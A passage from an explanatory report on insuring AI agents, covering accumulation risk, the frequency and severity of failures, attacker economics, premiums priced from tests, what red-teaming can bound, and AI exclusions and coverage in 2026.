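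Insurers find such concentrations through *accumulation modeling*. They record which suppliers each customer depends on, then estimate the total claims if one supplier fails. Cyber insurers already do this for cloud outages, and *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) offers guidelines for choosing a mix of customers that stays diversified during an outage. An insurer of AI agents would need to record the model, version and main tools each customer uses. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same providers. Accumulation modeling can show that a defect would affect 1,000 customers, but the 1% chance of the defect is still a judgment.

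### New versions change both frequency and severity

Suppose a company's agent carries out one million tasks a year, fails on 1% of them and loses $100 per failure, for an expected annual loss of $1 million. A new version fails on 0.4% of tasks. Because it is more reliable, the company triples its use and allows it to issue refunds, and the average failure now costs $400. The expected annual loss is 3,000,000 × 0.004 × $400 = $4.8 million. An insurer that updated the failure rate and usage but kept the old severity of $100 per failure would expect $1.2 million.

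Trout and colleagues argue that something like this is happening across the market. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and issues a certification standard for agents, so the company stands to gain if insurers adopt the report's advice on testing and certification. The other authors include employees of insurers and AI developers, and they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

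The report's data mainly cover frequency. From 2023 to 2025, the company's index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and its index of usage by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. The ratio would also fall if the public reports and lawsuits used to build the incident index grew more slowly than usage. Even if the decline is real, an insurer that charged by revenue or headcount would have faced about four times as many incidents for about the same premium.

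The judgment that the largest losses are growing is based on a few prominent cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were filing wrongful death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues think some of those suits could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

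The cases don't show that the severity distribution has changed. When incidents become four times as common, the largest one tends to grow even if the distribution stays the same. With system C's Pareto exponent of 1.5, it would grow by a factor of about 2.5. A stronger reason to think the distribution has changed is that companies are giving agents more consequential work, and an agent that can move money can lose more of it than one that only writes text.

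Trout and colleagues also expect actuarial models to always lag behind the technology. They cite estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, three-year-old claims come from agents that could handle tasks only about 1/500 as long as today's agents can. An insurer could give old claims less weight, but if it halved their weight every four months, its estimates would be no more precise than those from one year of claims at full weight, however many years of claims it had.

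This is a serious problem for estimates of frequency, but less so for severity. A leaked customer record costs about the same whichever model leaked it, and Trout and colleagues propose estimating severity partly from similar incidents that didn't involve AI. An insurer can therefore keep a severity distribution for each type of failure and update only the failure rates with each release. This doesn't help with failures that no earlier system could cause, which may include the largest.

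Rapid change also benefits insurers. When developers replace much of the software every few months, hidden defects have less time to build up, so Trout and colleagues expect fewer of the long delays between cause and claim that made toxic chemicals so costly to insure.

### Attackers and customers are not random samples

Model E, from the section on rare outputs, fails on 1 in 20,000 randomly chosen queries, but half the time on the worst ones. If one query in 1,000 came from someone who knew and used one of those worst queries, the overall failure rate would be about 11 times as high.

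Attackers also choose their targets, so the chance of a shared fault can depend on the number of customers. Suppose an exploit costs $1 million to develop and earns the attacker $500 per customer. The attacker would lose money targeting a model with 1,000 customers but make $4 million targeting one with 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee show that when the attacker's reward grows with the number of users and the cost does not, a larger group faces a higher expected loss per member in its worst cases. Adding customers then makes the insurer worse off, whereas in the common-shock example it only stops helping.

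An insurer can respond by modeling attacks as a separate type of loss. The frequency of these losses is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. The insurer can count attempts from logs and estimate the chance of success by having people imitate attackers. Both numbers change as attackers learn, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

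Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, warn that companies with riskier AI systems are more likely to seek insurance, while insurers can't easily see how well a company controls its system. A premium based on the average company would then be too low for the companies that buy insurance. The insurer has to test each applicant's own system to set a suitable price.

### Pricing from tests instead of past claims

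The main reply to the lack of stable claims data is to price from tests of the current system. Trout and colleagues propose the formula

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments / (1 − profit margin).

The severity comes from incident data and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail. The probability comes from performance evaluations, which simulate the agent's normal work. Exposure is measured usage, and the adjustments account for the system's safeguards, the industry and accumulation risk.

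Suppose an agent makes a costly mistake in three of 10,000 simulated tasks. Similar mistakes by human staff cost $2,000 on average, and the company expects to run 500,000 tasks a year. Before the adjustments, the expected loss is

0.0003 × $2,000 × 500,000 = $300,000.

Unlike claims data, the test can be specific to one company's prompts, tools and permissions, and the insurer can repeat it after every update. But it produced only three failures, so the 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, giving an expected loss anywhere from $62,000 to $877,000. A larger test would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for differences between simulated and real tasks.

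Software can produce test data in bulk. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an agent carried out 68,058 office tasks in an isolated workspace, and fixed rules converted the results into incidents and losses for 300 simulated firms. The agent's failures were real, but the dollar amounts came from the rules, as in Xu and colleagues' work.

The accumulation adjustment is the hardest to set. In the example with 1,000 customers, it would have to multiply the premium by about 3.6 to pay for the capital that a shared fault requires. That factor depends almost entirely on the assumed 1% chance of a fault, which tests of a single customer's system can't measure. Trout and colleagues call this the area of greatest uncertainty.

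### Whether red-teaming can bound the largest loss

Red-teaming gives a lower bound on the largest loss a system can cause. A red team finds the worst result it can produce with its own skill, time and access, and the worst possible result is at least that bad. Trout and colleagues overstate what such a test can establish when they say that red-teaming "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution" and argue that a system that never leaks customer data under sustained attack has a meaningfully smaller tail risk.

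Even an attacker with no more skill than the testers would probably do worse damage, given enough attempts. If testers make 1,000 attempts and attackers later make a million of the same kind, the worst result will come from an attacker 99.9% of the time. Trout and colleagues' own qualifications support this, since they define red-teaming as an effort with limited means and want testers to repeat it as attack methods improve.

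An upper bound on the loss has to come from what the system can do. If an agent can pay only from an account that holds $10,000, with no overdraft, it can't send away more than $10,000 before someone refills the account. Red-teaming can help check that this restriction works. But the restriction limits only the direct loss. A missed payment could still halt a factory, and the customer could sue for far more than $10,000. For the insurer, the policy limit is a more dependable upper bound than any test result.

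### Cover and exclusions in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so it was often unclear whether they covered AI losses. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Lyons compares it with hacking losses 20 years ago, which ordinary policies covered without pricing them. Insurers later excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

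The same change has begun for AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover if they arise out of generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The other two remove only some of these. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly to read "arising out of".

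Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed by April to use these forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. These are filing records, so the count doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI in September.

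Some insurers now explicitly cover AI risks. CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley made a similar change (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). In November, Cowbell introduced a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on offer in mid-2026 at $50 million. They believe total cover for a single large company could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and standards.

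Whether insurers exclude or cover AI losses also affects what they will know later. An excluded loss may never enter an insurer's claims records, but under a policy written for AI agents, the insurer would record the loss separately, with its cause and cost.
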